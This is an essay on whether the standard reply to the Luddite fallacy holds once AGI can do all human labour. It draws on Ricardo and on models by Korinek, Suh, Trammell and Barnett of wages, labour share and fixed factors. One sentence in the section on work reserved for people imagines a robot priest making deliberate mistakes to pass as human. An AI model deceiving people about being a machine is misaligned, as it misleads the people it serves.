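# Does the reply to the Luddite fallacy survive AGI that can replace all human labour?

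## The Luddite fallacy, the standard reply to it, and what the reply assumes

The Luddite fallacy is the inference that labour-saving machines must cause lasting unemployment, or lower wages, across a whole economy. The name comes from the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machinery between 1811 and 1816. Economists' standard reply is that automation lowers costs, raises demand and creates new tasks, so labour as a whole stays in demand. The past two centuries support this reply, since wages in the industrial countries have risen a great deal while machines have taken over one trade after another.

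Artificial general intelligence (AGI) poses a new problem for the reply. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) defines AGI as AI that can perform every task humans can perform. A weaver who lost his job to a power loom could move to work that a loom could not do, but it is hard to say what work would be left for someone replaced by AGI.

### From the Luddites to the lump of labour

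The Luddites may not have believed the fallacy named after them. Tom Walker (2007), in *Why economists dislike a lump of labor*, questioned whether the fallacy that economists attack is authentic. Blogging as Sandwichman in 2018, he offered $100 for each verified statement by a Luddite that the amount of work is fixed. He had read a volume of their writings without finding one. By his account, they fought wage cuts, poor conditions, oppressive employment law and shoddy goods that spoiled the market.

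David Ricardo was a more formidable advocate of this fear. In 1821 he added a chapter called "On Machinery" to the third edition of *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, retracting his earlier view that machines benefit every class. He now wrote that the workers' opinion that machinery often harms them "is not founded on prejudice and error". His example is a capitalist with £20,000, of which £7,000 is in buildings and tools and £13,000 pays the year's wages. The workers normally produce goods worth £15,000, enough to replace the £13,000 and leave £2,000 of profit. One year he has half of them build a machine. He ends that year with a machine worth £7,500 and goods worth £7,500. After taking his usual £2,000 profit, he is no poorer, but he has only £5,500 left for wages, less than half the previous amount.

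Ricardo did not want to discourage the use of machines. He expected cheaper goods to raise saving, and the new capital to fund jobs for at least some of the workers whom machines had displaced. He also thought that capital invested at home would always create demand for some labour, because "machinery cannot be worked without the assistance of men" and men have to help make it. That would no longer be true if AGI and robots could make and run the machines without people.

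The "lump of labour" has a separate history. In *As Common as Ditchwater* (2016), Sandwichman traces the idea to Dorning Rasbotham, who wrote of a "certain quantity of labour to be performed" in the eighteenth century. The words "lump o' labour" appear in an 1843 novel by John Mills, where they mean a stretch of effort that ought to earn its reward. *As Common as Ditchwater* credits David Schloss with inventing a "theory of the Lump of Labour" in an 1891 article on why working men disliked piece-work. Schloss described a dockyard worker on piece rates who was making twice as many washers as before and felt guilty because he thought he was taking another man's work. Schloss attributed this guilt to a belief that the amount of work was fixed and that each man should spread it thin. Sandwichman thinks this a caricature of what workers believed. Economists now apply the phrase well beyond piece-work.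 The St. Louis Fed's *Examining the "Lump of Labor" Fallacy Using a Simple Economic Model* (2020) defines the fallacy as the belief that a fixed amount of work determines the number of jobs, so that jobs can only pass from one worker to another.

People regularly make this charge against fears about AI. David George (2026), in *The “AI Job Apocalypse” Is a Complete Fantasy*, calls talk of a "permanent underclass" the lump-of-labour fallacy "with updated branding". George, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argues mainly from precedent. Farming employed roughly a third of American workers early in the twentieth century and about 2% by 2017, while farm output almost tripled. After spreadsheets came in, the country lost about a million bookkeepers and gained about 1.5 million financial analysts. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The AI job apocalypse is ‘unhelpful marketing, bad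 economics and worse history’*, noted that the firm has billions invested in AI companies, but added that this does not make George's argument wrong. He contrasted that argument with the economist Anton Korinek's view that if the quest for AGI succeeds, "labor itself becomes optional for the economy".

### Wages, labour's share and total income

George and Korinek could both be right, because "harm to workers" can refer to several quantities. The real wage is the amount of goods an hour's pay buys. The labour share is the fraction of total income paid for work. If people work L hours at a wage w, and total income is Y, the labour share is wL/Y. Suppose that AGI multiplies total income by ten and hours stay the same. If the labour share then falls from 60% to 6%, the wage is unchanged. If it falls to 3%, the wage halves, and if it falls to 12%, the wage doubles.

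In economic theory, the wage in a competitive market equals the marginal product of labour, the extra output from one more unit of work. An employer who paid more would lose money on the last hour of work, and one who paid less would lose the worker to a rival. Likewise, the return on capital equals the marginal product of capital. Automation raises wages by making the economy more productive (the productivity effect) and lowers them by crowding workers into fewer tasks (the displacement effect). Capital accumulation, the growth in the stock of machines, buildings and computers through saving and investment, normally helps workers by giving each one more to work with. A fixed factor is an input, such as land or minerals, whose supply nobody can increase.

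Much then depends on how easily one input can replace another, which is measured by the elasticity of substitution. This is the percentage by which the ratio in which two inputs are used changes when their relative price changes by 1%. If it is below one, the inputs are gross complements, and when one becomes more plentiful, its share of income falls. If it is above one, they are gross substitutes, and the share of the more plentiful input rises. If it is infinite, they are perfect substitutes, and a fixed number of units of one can always replace one unit of the other. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, put the elasticity between capital and labour today at one or below.

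The process might end in full automation, where machines can do every task in production. It might also end in what the economist William Nordhaus calls an economic singularity, where growth keeps accelerating because information technology replaces other inputs. He dates its start to when growth reaches 20% a year.

### The premises of the standard reply

Written out in steps, the standard reply runs as follows.

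1. Human wants are not fixed. People who can have more of something, or something new, generally take it.
2. Automation makes production cheaper, which raises real incomes, and people spend the gain on more of the same goods or on different ones.
3. Supplying those goods involves some tasks that only people can do.
4. Workers whom machines displace can move to those tasks.

George's argument is mostly about human wants. He writes that the fear of AI makes sense only if human wants and ideas "suddenly freeze". He accepts that demand for a particular good can run out, since nobody needs a drawer full of smartphones, but finds it absurd that demand for thinking could run out. As evidence that displaced workers find other jobs, he cites American travel agencies, which employ about half as many people as in 2000. The others found work elsewhere, and pay at the agencies has risen from 87% of the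 average to 99%.

All this may be right without settling whether the reply survives AGI. Suppose that AI makes legal advice very cheap, that people buy ten times as much of it, and that they spend what they save on hobbies nobody has yet thought of. If machines can do the legal work and every task involved in supplying the hobbies, the new demand is for more machines. Wants and income have grown without raising the demand for labour. In each of George's precedents, the displaced workers moved to tasks that the new machine could not do. Tractors could not nurse patients, and early spreadsheets could add up columns, but a person still had to decide which columns were worth adding.

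One can therefore forecast falling wages under AGI without assuming a lump of labour. The forecast requires only the assumption that no task will still need a person. Ricardo came to think that machines could harm workers, but in the same chapter he still agreed with Adam Smith that the desire for conveniences and ornaments has no certain boundary.

*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024) uses changes in which inputs were scarce to explain why displaced workers have always found other work. Before the Industrial Revolution, output depended on land and labour: Y = A·F(T, L), where A is technology, T is land and L is labour. Land was fixed while the population grew, so each extra worker added less output, and wages stayed at subsistence. In the industrial age, output became Y = A·F(K, L). Investment could expand capital, K, with few limits, and technology advanced quickly.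 Labour became the scarce input because nobody could produce it on demand, and its marginal product rose as output grew roughly twenty-fold. With AGI and capable robots, the formula becomes Y = A·F(K, L + M), where M stands for machines that do what people do. Firms can produce M in factories, so labour is no longer the bottleneck and loses the scarcity that made it so well paid.

On this account, the standard reply has held up in a period when machines replaced some tasks and labour stayed scarce in the rest. That record is good evidence about machines of this kind, but much weaker evidence about the L + M case, which has no precedent. It is still reasonable to doubt how soon, or how completely, any real economy will resemble that case.

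### Able, cheaper, in use

The claim that AI will substitute for all labour can mean that machines can do every task, that they can do every task more cheaply than a person, or that firms and households actually use them for every task. Full automation, as defined above, means only the first. A machine that cooks a decent dinner for $500 is able to do a cook's work, but it costs too much to replace cooks.

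Machines that can do people's work tend to become cheaper than people, however, and Trammell and Korinek show how this can happen even if robots never improve. In their model, capital is either equipment, which helps workers, or robots, which do the same work as people. At first nobody builds robots, because equipment earns more. As the economy grows, wages rise but the return on equipment does not, so robots become a steadily better investment by comparison. If a robot that replaces one worker costs 1/θ units of output, and equipment earns a share α of income, it becomes worth building robots when capital per worker passes (1/θ)·α/(1−α). If α is one third and a robot costs 100 units, that threshold is 50 units of capital per worker. From then on, capital and labour are perfect substitutes at the margin, and further accumulation no longer raises wages. Ricardo made an early version of this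 point in 1821, when he observed that machinery "can frequently not be employed until labour rises".

Even if a machine can do a job, people may not want to use it. Korinek and Suh call jobs that a society reserves for humans "nostalgic jobs", with priests and judges as examples, and find that enough of them could keep labour scarce and wages growing even when full automation is technically possible. The standard reply relies on the limits of machines, and their result would preserve a version of it that relies on preference and law instead.

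### New tasks

A defender of the reply can object that the list of tasks is not fixed. Korinek and Suh credit Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, as well as David Autor, with observing that innovation typically creates new job tasks. George makes the same point with the statistic that most of the new jobs created since 1940 did not exist in 1940. Nobody in 1940 could have named those jobs, so our failure to name the jobs of 2060 does not prove that there will be none.

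Korinek and Suh answer by dividing work into smaller tasks. Occupational databases list large tasks such as "teach theories of economics", which involves recalling theories, putting them in order, preparing slides, speaking, working out what a student's question means, and noticing from students' faces that they haven't followed. At the smaller level, which Korinek and Suh call atomistic, innovation only recombines what people could already do. For example, prompt engineering was a new job when generative AI arrived, but it consists of deciding what output one wants, writing an instruction, reading and judging the result, and perhaps trying again. People did all of those things long before generative AI existed. An AI with every human ability would therefore already have the abilities that the next new job requires.

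This seems hard to dispute as a point about ability, but it is partly true by definition, because Korinek and Suh's model assumes that human work breaks down into unchanging elements. If there were no upper limit to the complexity of these elements, some would always remain for people, a case they also model. And a machine that can perform every element may still be slow or expensive at a new combination of them, so people could earn a living for a while by moving to whatever work is newest. Autor's own optimism about AI is conditional. He thinks that AI, used well, could help restore middle-skill work, and he calls this "not a forecast but an argument about what is possible" (quoted by Lichtenberg).

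### Comparative advantage

Another defence grants that machines are better at everything but holds that people will still have work. It relies on comparative advantage, the principle that two parties gain from trade when each specialises in the tasks for which it gives up the least other output, even if one party is worse at every task.

Suppose a person can make 1 report or 1 meal in an hour, and a machine can make 100 reports or 10 meals. The machine gives up 10 reports for each meal it makes, while the person gives up only 1, so the person should cook. But nobody will pay a person more for a meal than a machine-made one costs, which caps the person's wage.

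| | Machine time at $20 an hour | Machine time at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a meal | $2 | $0.20 |
| Price of a report | $0.20 | $0.02 |
| Most the person can earn in an hour | $2 | $0.20 |
| What that wage buys | 1 meal or 10 reports | 1 meal or 10 reports |

As machine time gets cheaper, the money wage falls by nine tenths, to twenty cents, but the real wage, counted in meals and reports, does not fall, because prices fall too. The person is also better off than when working alone, which yields at most one report an hour. So the defence is sound within its limits, and the drop in the money wage does not by itself imply ruin.

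The trouble is that people need things whose price does not follow the price of machine time. Say that a room and the energy to heat it cost $8 a day, because a data centre would pay that much for the same site and the same power. Eight hours of cooking at $2 brings in $16, which covers it. Eight hours at $0.20 brings in $1.60. Korinek (2024), in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, expects relative prices to move in roughly this way, with computers, robots and human labour perhaps becoming cheaper while energy, food and housing become dearer. Trade protects the real wage only for as long as people can still afford the land and energy they live on. (The meals in the table need farmland too, which the example leaves out.)

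Trammell and Korinek compare the arrival of humanoid robots to immigration. If the newcomers have the same mix of skills as the natives, wages return to their earlier level once the economy has built enough capital to equip everybody. If their skills differ, some native workers lose, but the natives' total wages must rise. The comparison assumes constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling every input doubles output. It also assumes that no input, such as land, is in fixed supply.

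### Wages below subsistence, and the case of the horses

Matthew Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, bases his argument on that missing input. He starts from a textbook production function, Y = A·Lᵃ·Kᵇ, where L is labour and K is capital, which gives a wage of a·A·Lᵃ⁻¹·Kᵇ. Since a is less than one, more labour lowers the wage if nothing else changes. AGI that can fully substitute for workers amounts to a huge increase in L. With a at 0.6, ten times the labour working with the same capital would cut the wage by about 60%.

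Barnett calls this version imprecise, because AGI would also help to build factories and invent things, and both raise wages. He thinks wages may well hold up or rise for many years, but he is pessimistic about the long run. Productivity growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so technology must level off at some point. After that, adding machines and capital to the same land and energy lowers the marginal product of labour. In the agrarian past, wages had a floor. When pay fell below subsistence, people died, labour became scarcer and pay recovered. Under AGI, the floor is the cost of running a machine, which may be less than the cost of feeding a person. Ricardo described the same problem on a farm with a hundred men, where the owner finds that the food for fifty of them would produce more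 if he fed it to horses.

Barnett puts the chance of wages falling below subsistence at about 1 in 3 within 20 years and 2 in 3 within 100. These are guesses, as he says. The 20-year estimate looks weaker because technology can hardly reach its limits by 2045, so the estimate depends on the short-run mechanism. That mechanism requires AGI to multiply much faster than railways and factories for a long time. If capital catches up, the immigration comparison suggests that wages recover.

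He has a better answer to the lump-of-labour charge, which is that his claim is about wages, not welfare. He does not claim that there will be no jobs, because someone who will work for next to nothing can always find one. But comparative advantage is consistent with a wage too low to buy enough food. He does not predict starvation either, because people could live on dividends, state support or charity.

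One objection is that AI is a tool, and therefore capital, and that more capital has always been good for wages. Trammell and Korinek give this some support by showing that when output depends only on capital and labour, with constant returns, adding capital never lowers the marginal product of labour. For wages to fall, something else is needed, such as scarce land or a shift of investment from the equipment workers use to robots.

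Horses are the usual example of workers who were replaced by machines and did not find new work. After centuries of ploughing and hauling, their numbers collapsed when motor vehicles and tractors could do nearly all of that work for less. This happened even though the amount of haulage was not fixed. The world moves far more freight now than it did in 1900, but without horses. Unlike horses, people can learn to operate the machines that replace them, but this helps only while the machines need operators. People can also vote and own land and shares, which affects their income more than their wages.

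Trammell and Korinek draw a more optimistic lesson from horses and sailboats. Both do a far smaller share of tasks than they once did, yet total real spending on them has since risen and fallen without approaching zero. This is limited comfort, because far fewer horses now share the spending, and nobody proposes reducing the number of people in the same way. But it shows that something can lose nearly all its practical uses and keep some buyers. Korinek conjectures that people may stay in demand for childcare, sport, the arts, religious services and the oversight of AI, where customers care that a human does the work. He and Trammell do not think economic theory can determine what such work would pay relative to everything else.

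## How wages rise and then collapse in Korinek and Suh's model

The standard reply depends on a supply of tasks that only people can do. Korinek and Suh modelled what happens to wages as that supply shrinks on the way to AGI. They found that automation can raise wages for a long time and then lower them quickly, while there are still some tasks that only people can do.

### Tasks and the threshold

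Korinek and Suh's model ranks atomistic tasks by complexity, which they suggest measuring by how much computation a machine needs to do the task. Adding up figures in a spreadsheet takes very little, while walking over uneven ground takes a great deal, even though people do it without thinking. At any moment, only labour can do tasks above a certain threshold of complexity. Either capital or labour can do the tasks below it, where one unit of capital does as much as one unit of labour. The threshold rises exponentially at a pace set outside the model, much as chip performance has doubled about every two years under Moore's law. The letter Φ stands for the share of tasks below the threshold.

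Korinek and Suh treat tasks as gross complements, which means that doing more of one task only partly makes up for a shortage of another. For example, a hospital that can read ten times as many scans will not treat ten times as many patients with the same number of nurses. In most of their simulations, they set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.5. At that value, output equals the level of technology divided by the average of 1/y across all tasks, where y is the amount of capital or labour used in a task. A severe shortage in a few tasks therefore holds down the output of the whole economy.

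Suppose the economy has K units of capital and L units of labour, machines can do a share Φ of tasks, and firms use people only for the rest. Each automated task then gets K/Φ units of capital, and each human-only task gets L/(1−Φ) units of labour. This arrangement is best as long as K/Φ is larger than L/(1−Φ), because a worker then adds more in a human-only task than in an automated one. Under this condition, labour is scarce and the wage is above the return on capital. Korinek and Suh think this describes the past 200 years.

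Further automation spreads the same capital over more tasks and crowds the same workers into fewer. The amounts per task become equal when

K/L = Φ/(1−Φ).

Past that boundary, there are more workers than the human-only tasks can usefully employ, so some return to tasks that machines also do. In those tasks a worker produces as much as a unit of capital, and competition lowers all wages to what a unit of capital earns, even in human-only tasks. Output becomes A(K + L), and the wage and the return on capital both equal A.

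The position of the boundary does not depend on the elasticity of substitution. Once there are enough workers to do the remaining human tasks, those workers earn no premium, however essential the tasks are.

### A worked example

In an economy with 10 units of capital, 1 unit of labour, A = 1 and an elasticity of 0.5, the boundary is at Φ = 10/11, or about 91%. Up to that point, output is Y = 1/(Φ²/10 + (1−Φ)²) and the wage is w = Y²(1−Φ)².

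| Share of tasks automated | Output | Wage | Return on a unit of capital | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 | 0.03 | 91% |
| 70% | 7.2 | 4.7 | 0.25 | 65% |
| 80% | 9.6 | 3.7 | 0.59 | 38% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.2 | 0.98 | 11% |
| 10/11 or more | 11.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 9% |

With no automation, the capital is unused and workers have to do every task. When machines take over half the tasks, workers can concentrate on the other half, and almost all the gain goes to them. The wage peaks just before 70% of tasks are automated.

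Wages later fall because the displacement effect outgrows the productivity effect. When 50% of tasks are automated, automating one more percentage point raises the wage by about 6.5% through the productivity effect and lowers it by about 4% through displacement. At 80%, the productivity effect raises the wage by only about 4.6%, while displacement lowers it by 10%. Displacement is stronger at 80% because one point is then a twentieth of the tasks left to people, compared with a fiftieth at 50%.

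The wage collapses to A, the return on capital, not to zero. The worker then earns the same wage as in an economy without machines, although output is eleven times as large. In Korinek and Suh's model, a single household both works and owns the capital, so its total income never falls. The income of a household that owned no capital would fall back to its starting level.

With the same capital and labour but an elasticity of 0.2, the wage stays high for longer and drops faster. Korinek and Suh find that it climbs until machines do about 83% of tasks, then falls by about 85%. When Korinek showed this result in a lecture, he warned that it was one simulation with particular parameter values. But it gives another reason to doubt the argument from precedent, because two centuries of automation with rising wages are what the model predicts for an economy that has not yet reached the peak.

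### The race with capital

The example holds capital fixed, which makes the outlook for workers too bleak. Automation raises the return on capital, so people save and invest more, and the extra capital makes labour scarcer again. At 90% automation, the wage is 1.2 with 10 units of capital, 3.9 with 20 and about 30 with 100. Korinek and Suh therefore describe the path of wages as a race between automation and capital accumulation.

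As automation advances, capital must grow faster and faster to keep labour scarce. The economy needs more than 9 units of capital per worker when 90% of tasks are automated, 99 at 99%, and 999 at 99.9%. The requirement roughly doubles each time the share of tasks left to people halves.

Whether capital can keep up depends on how many very complex tasks there are. Korinek and Suh first suppose that complexity has no upper limit and follows a Pareto distribution, which has a long tail of ever harder tasks. Under this assumption, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year. The fraction is small if the tail is thick or if the threshold rises slowly.

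The outcome depends on how that fraction compares with the long-run growth rate of capital, which in the model is (A − ρ − δ)/η. Here ρ is the rate at which households discount the future, δ is the rate at which capital wears out, and η measures households' reluctance to let consumption vary over time. Korinek and Suh use A = 0.5, ρ = 0.04, δ = 0.1 and η = 2, which gives 18% a year. If machines take over more than 18% of the remaining human tasks each year, capital grows too slowly to keep up and the wage ends at A. Below 9%, wages grow at twice the rate of automation, so faster automation is good for workers, and labour keeps a positive share of income.

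Between 9% and 18%, wages grow for ever but more slowly than output, so workers keep getting richer while labour's share of output shrinks towards zero. Korinek and Suh state in their proposition that the share tends to one in this range, but the growth rates in the same proposition imply that it tends to zero.

In one version of their abstract, Korinek and Suh write that wages can keep rising if the distribution of task complexity has a thick enough tail. In the National Bureau of Economic Research version, the condition is that automation is slow enough. The two conditions are equivalent in the model because only the fraction of remaining tasks automated each year matters.

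If complexity does have an upper limit, the threshold eventually passes it, and after that no amount of capital can make labour scarce. The change is abrupt. In the worked example, unlimited capital would raise the wage to 100 at 90% automation and to 10,000 at 99%, but at 100% the wage is 1 however much capital there is.

Korinek and Suh justify the limit on task complexity by pointing out that the human brain has finite computing capacity. This seems a good reason to think such a limit exists, but it doesn't show how far automation is from reaching it. A very long but finite tail of complex tasks could look endless for generations. Still, an endless tail can keep wages from collapsing only because AGI, as they define it, would then never arrive.

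### Four simulations

Korinek and Suh simulate four cases, starting from an economy in which machines do 61% of tasks and labour receives 66% of income. These starting values imply a wage of about 1.4. A fall to A, which is 0.5, would cut the wage by nearly two thirds.

In the business-as-usual case, the tail of more complex tasks is endless, and machines take over 1% of the remaining human tasks each year. Output grows by about 2% a year, as it has in rich countries over the past century, and total wages rise almost as fast.

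Both AGI cases assume that there is a hardest task. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, estimated in May 2023 that AGI might be 5 to 20 years away, and Korinek and Suh use the two ends of his range as their timelines. When full automation takes 20 years, machines take over about 2% of all tasks each year. Wages rise a little at first and collapse before the 20 years are up. When full automation takes 5 years, wages collapse after about 3. In both cases, growth settles at 18% a year, enough to double the economy about every four years. This growth rate is sensitive to A. If A were 0.3, the formula above would give 8%.

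In the last case, a burst of automation takes over a large share of tasks within a few years, but an endless tail of harder tasks remains. Wages collapse much as in the five-year case, because there is not yet enough capital to make labour scarce. Capital then catches up, and from around year 9 wages rise above the return on capital and start growing again. Workers would be right to expect a recovery, but it would come only after years of very low pay.

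This may be the most relevant case if AI masters office work long before robots can do physical work. Korinek estimates that only 10 to 20% of the economy is purely cognitive, so even superhuman software would leave physical work to do in most jobs.

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) model this kind of partial automation in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a newer working paper from the AI developer Anthropic's research institute. They also set the elasticity between tasks at 0.5, but they stop at 2030 and let AI do only cognitive tasks. In their most extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. Pay in cognitive occupations is then 11.5% lower than it would be without AI, and pay in all other occupations is 34% higher. Total output is 32% higher, while the labour share drops from 60% to 45%. If the share would otherwise have stayed at 60%, workers'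 total pay is about what it would have been without AI, so there is no general collapse in wages.

Korinek and Suh's main simulations cannot show differences in pay between workers, because all the workers in them are alike. In an extension, workers differ in the most complex task they can do. Once automation reaches that task, a worker earns only the return on capital. The remaining workers earn more and more, but their number shrinks. The average wage could therefore keep rising for some time after most people's pay had collapsed.

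The simulations also let capital move freely from one task to another, which real equipment often cannot do. Korinek and Suh consider a batch of tasks that become automatable all at once, before firms have built the computers to do them. Wages fall while firms build the computers, since each new one replaces people on those tasks. Once no people work on those tasks, further computers make the remaining human work more valuable, and wages recover. The computers earn exceptional returns until supply catches up.

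### Automated research

All these results hold technology, A, fixed. After the collapse the wage equals A, so better technology raises it one for one.

Korinek and Suh add a research sector in which machines can also take over tasks. Let Γ be the share of research tasks automated, and let θ describe how existing knowledge affects new discoveries. If θ is −2, doubling A cuts the discoveries from a given research effort to a quarter. Growth becomes explosive when

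Γ / ((1−Φ)(1−θ)) > 1.

In Korinek and Suh's model, output and wages both reach infinity in finite time if enough of production and research is automated. More output provides more machines, the machines make discoveries, and the discoveries raise output. With θ at −2, automating just over 30% of research is enough if 90% of production is automated, but even fully automated research would fall short if only half of production is. No real economy can reach infinite output, and Korinek and Suh expect fixed factors to slow both production and research eventually. Their proof also uses an elasticity of one between production tasks, which makes bottlenecks milder than they are at 0.5.

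Korinek and colleagues find that automated research has a much smaller effect in the near term. In all their scenarios, it raises output per worker by well under 1% by 2030, because physical tasks such as laboratory work hold it back. They think this is probably an underestimate, since the model leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation. Even so, wages could collapse quickly, years before research made up for the loss. Research also would not restore the labour share. Once labour and capital are interchangeable, that share is L/(K + L), which shrinks as capital grows, whatever the level of productivity, A.

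### Work reserved for people

A society that keeps nostalgic jobs for people can also sustain wages, though it loses more and more output by doing so. Suppose that in the worked example it reserves 5% of all tasks for people. With 10 units of capital this has no effect on wages, because labour becomes scarce, and wages benefit, only once capital grows beyond 19 units per worker.

| Units of capital | Wage, full automation | Wage, 5% of tasks reserved | Output lost by reserving them |
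|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1 | none |
| 100 | 1 | 19 | 14% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 216 | 71% |

The loss grows because the reserved tasks become the bottleneck for everything else. Korinek and Suh find the same pattern when a government slows automation to make wages grow as fast as possible. In their 20-year AGI case, the government has no reason to intervene until about year 14. After that it holds automation back, and wages grow exponentially instead of collapsing. The lost output is small at first, but eventually the economy gives up almost everything it could have produced. Part of that output could have gone to workers as transfers, so higher wages are a poor measure of whether the policy helps them. The exercise leaves out foreign competitors who might automate anyway.

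Work reserved for humans is unlikely to stay reserved by itself. Korinek and Suh mention that if AI judges proved fairer and more consistent than human ones, leaving cases to people might become hard to defend. Customers might also become unable to tell human workers from machines. A robot priest could understand its parishioners better than any human priest, and make a few deliberate mistakes to pass as human.

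How much such jobs would pay depends on whether customers accept substitutes. The table assumes an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, which means that more of other goods can hardly make up for less human work. That may be true of judges if the law requires them to be human. It is less clearly true of childcare or live music, where customers might prefer a person but choose a machine if the person cost a hundred times as much. If people switch readily, the share of spending that goes to human work falls as machine-made goods multiply.

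Even then, pay need not fall, as continued spending on horses and sailboats suggests. Trammell and Korinek also point to growth models in which new products keep appearing while the real amount spent on each older one stays constant. If human services followed that pattern, though they need not, the people providing them would earn a steady living while the economy grew enormously.

### How far the wage would fall

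The level to which wages collapse is less secure than the rest of the model. In the 2025 revision of their survey, Trammell and Korinek accept that automation should raise wages at first, but they object that past data cannot tell us what the wage will be after full automation. (Korinek is an author of both works.)

Suppose that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is 0.5 and that output has followed Y = 1/(1/(AK) + 1/(BL)), where A and B are the productivity of capital and labour. One can rewrite the labour term as a/(aBL) for any positive number a. Because the a's cancel, output and wages are the same under both formulas for every amount of capital and labour, and no historical record could be used to tell the two formulas apart. But under full automation, when the inputs become perfect substitutes, the original formula becomes AK + BL and the rewritten one becomes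 AK + a²BL. The wage is then B under the original formula and a²B under the rewritten one, which is four times as high if a is 2 and a quarter as high if a is one half.

Korinek and Suh assume that a unit of capital and a unit of labour do the same amount of work in every automated task. This is a convenient choice of units, but it also determines how far wages fall. It leads to the loss of nearly two thirds in their simulations, while a different ratio of capital's productivity to labour's that fits the past equally well could leave workers better paid after full automation than before. Labour's share of total income still tends to zero whatever the ratio, because capital can keep growing while the number of people does not.

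## What decides wages and incomes when machines can do all work

Labour's share of income can shrink while wages rise, and this has probably happened already. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, estimate that a falling labour share accounted for 16% of the growth in American real wages between 1954 and 2019. They also estimate that wages in the United States and eleven other industrial countries would be higher if the share fell further, so more automation should raise pay. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) has a similar result for AI, with wages rising more slowly than output in its calibrated model.

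Those estimates come from economies where many tasks still need people. Trammell and Korinek's survey covers what could happen once machines can do that work. In nearly all its cases, labour's share of income goes to zero, but wages may soar, stagnate or fall.

### Exact and inexact substitutes

In the simplest case, machines and people are perfect substitutes, and output is Y = AK + BL, where K is the number of machines and L is the number of workers. Each worker adds B to output however many machines there are, so the wage stays at B.

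Total income meanwhile grows without limit, because machines can build machines. If machines and people at first produce equal amounts and the number of machines then grows a hundredfold, the labour share drops from 50% to about 1%. Growth accelerates if A, the rate at which machines can reproduce themselves, rises. The wage would still rise if someone found ways to make people more productive, but Trammell and Korinek expect research to concentrate on machines, since labour no longer limits output.

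Even a small difference between people and machines can keep wages rising, because whatever people do slightly differently becomes more valuable as machines become plentiful. Economists often write the elasticity of substitution, ε, as a substitution parameter ρ = (ε − 1)/ε, which is 0 when the elasticity is one and 1 when it is infinite. If the elasticity is constant and workers' own productivity does not change, the wage grows in proportion to output, Y, raised to the power 1 − ρ. With an elasticity of 1.25, ρ is 0.2, so a thousandfold rise in output raises wages about 250-fold, although the labour share falls to about a quarter of its starting value.

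Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, simulated this case. He held the number of workers constant, set the elasticity of substitution at 1.25 and let the productivity of capital improve by 10% a year. Growth became extremely fast after about 70 years. By year 80, nearly all income was going to capital, yet wages were growing by 200% a year.

This is the most favourable result for workers in the literature, but it probably does not apply to AGI. If machines can do every task as a person would, the elasticity is infinite, not 1.25. The result would hold only if nostalgic jobs, or something like them, kept human work distinct from machine work.

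The labour share can hold steady in one special case. Suppose machines can build more machines without help, but making consumer goods takes both capital and labour, with an elasticity of substitution between them of exactly one. Consumption then grows rapidly, labour keeps a constant share of it, and wages grow just as fast. Trammell and Korinek set this case aside because it depends on the elasticity being exactly one. If it were higher, the labour share would fall towards zero, and if it were lower, the shortage of labour would hold consumption back.

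### Robots that draw equipment away from workers

Wages can also fall because investors stop buying the equipment that people work with. A haulage firm that used to buy lorries for its drivers might buy driverless ones instead.

Trammell and Korinek model an economy in which either robots alone or people using equipment can make goods. Investors move their capital between the two until both earn the same return. If robots become four times as efficient, equipment has to earn four times as much as before, or nobody will keep money in it. With a capital exponent of 1/3, its return quadruples only when equipment per worker has fallen to an eighth of its original level. The wage is proportional to the cube root of equipment per worker, so it halves.

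Total output still rises, since capital moves only to where it produces more. Workers can avoid the loss if the technology they use improves fast enough, which at this exponent means more than half as fast as robots do.

The size of the effect depends on the model's assumptions. In the survey's other robot model, where robots also need equipment, the wage halves only if robots become eight times as productive.

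### Land, energy and other fixed factors

Trammell and Korinek add a third input to machines and people, a fixed factor they call land, and assume that it receives a constant share of income. Because the amount of land is fixed, each additional machine adds less output than the last. If only machines improve, wages rise when the share of income not going to land is greater than ρ, and fall when it is smaller. With a land share of 5%, wages fall only if the elasticity of substitution between machines and people is above 20.

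The table applies their formulas to an economy whose output has grown a thousandfold while workers' own productivity has stayed the same. The wage starts at 1 and the labour share at 60%.

| Elasticity | Wage without land | Wage with a 5% land share | Labour share without land |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 251 | 234 | 15% |
| 5 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 0.24% |
| 20 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.08% |
| Infinite | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.06% |

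Even if machines are perfect substitutes for workers, wages fall only 30% while output grows a thousandfold. That fall is measured against the price of goods in general. A worker who spends a third of his pay on rent would do worse, because land becomes more expensive relative to everything else.

Land also slows growth, though not by much if it receives 5% of income. Each 1% a year of technological progress would then support output growth of 20% a year, compared with 1.5% when capital receives a third of income. Trammell and Korinek doubt that resources will impose a hard limit soon. Natural resources receive less than 5% of income today, and people use less than one five-thousandth as much energy as sunlight delivers to the Earth's surface. But if land were a gross complement to everything else, its share of income would eventually rise towards 100% and growth would depend on using land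 better.

Korinek and Suh get a much harsher result when they add a fixed factor with a 10% share to their business-as-usual case, in which wages would otherwise rise for ever. Wages then peak after about 10 years, and after 25 years labour is no longer scarce and earns no more than a unit of capital. This happens because the fixed factor lowers the return on new capital until people stop adding to the stock, while automation continues. The wage approaches the sum of households' discount rate and the rate at which capital wears out. At the values in their other simulations, this sum is 0.14, compared with a wage of 0.5 after a collapse without a fixed factor.

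That simulation assumes no technological progress other than automation, so output eventually stops growing too. Steady progress would keep output growing but might not keep wages growing. Trammell and Korinek find that if progress makes people and machines equally more productive, the wage still stagnates in the long run, because extra capital offsets the gain.

### Pay and the price of computing power

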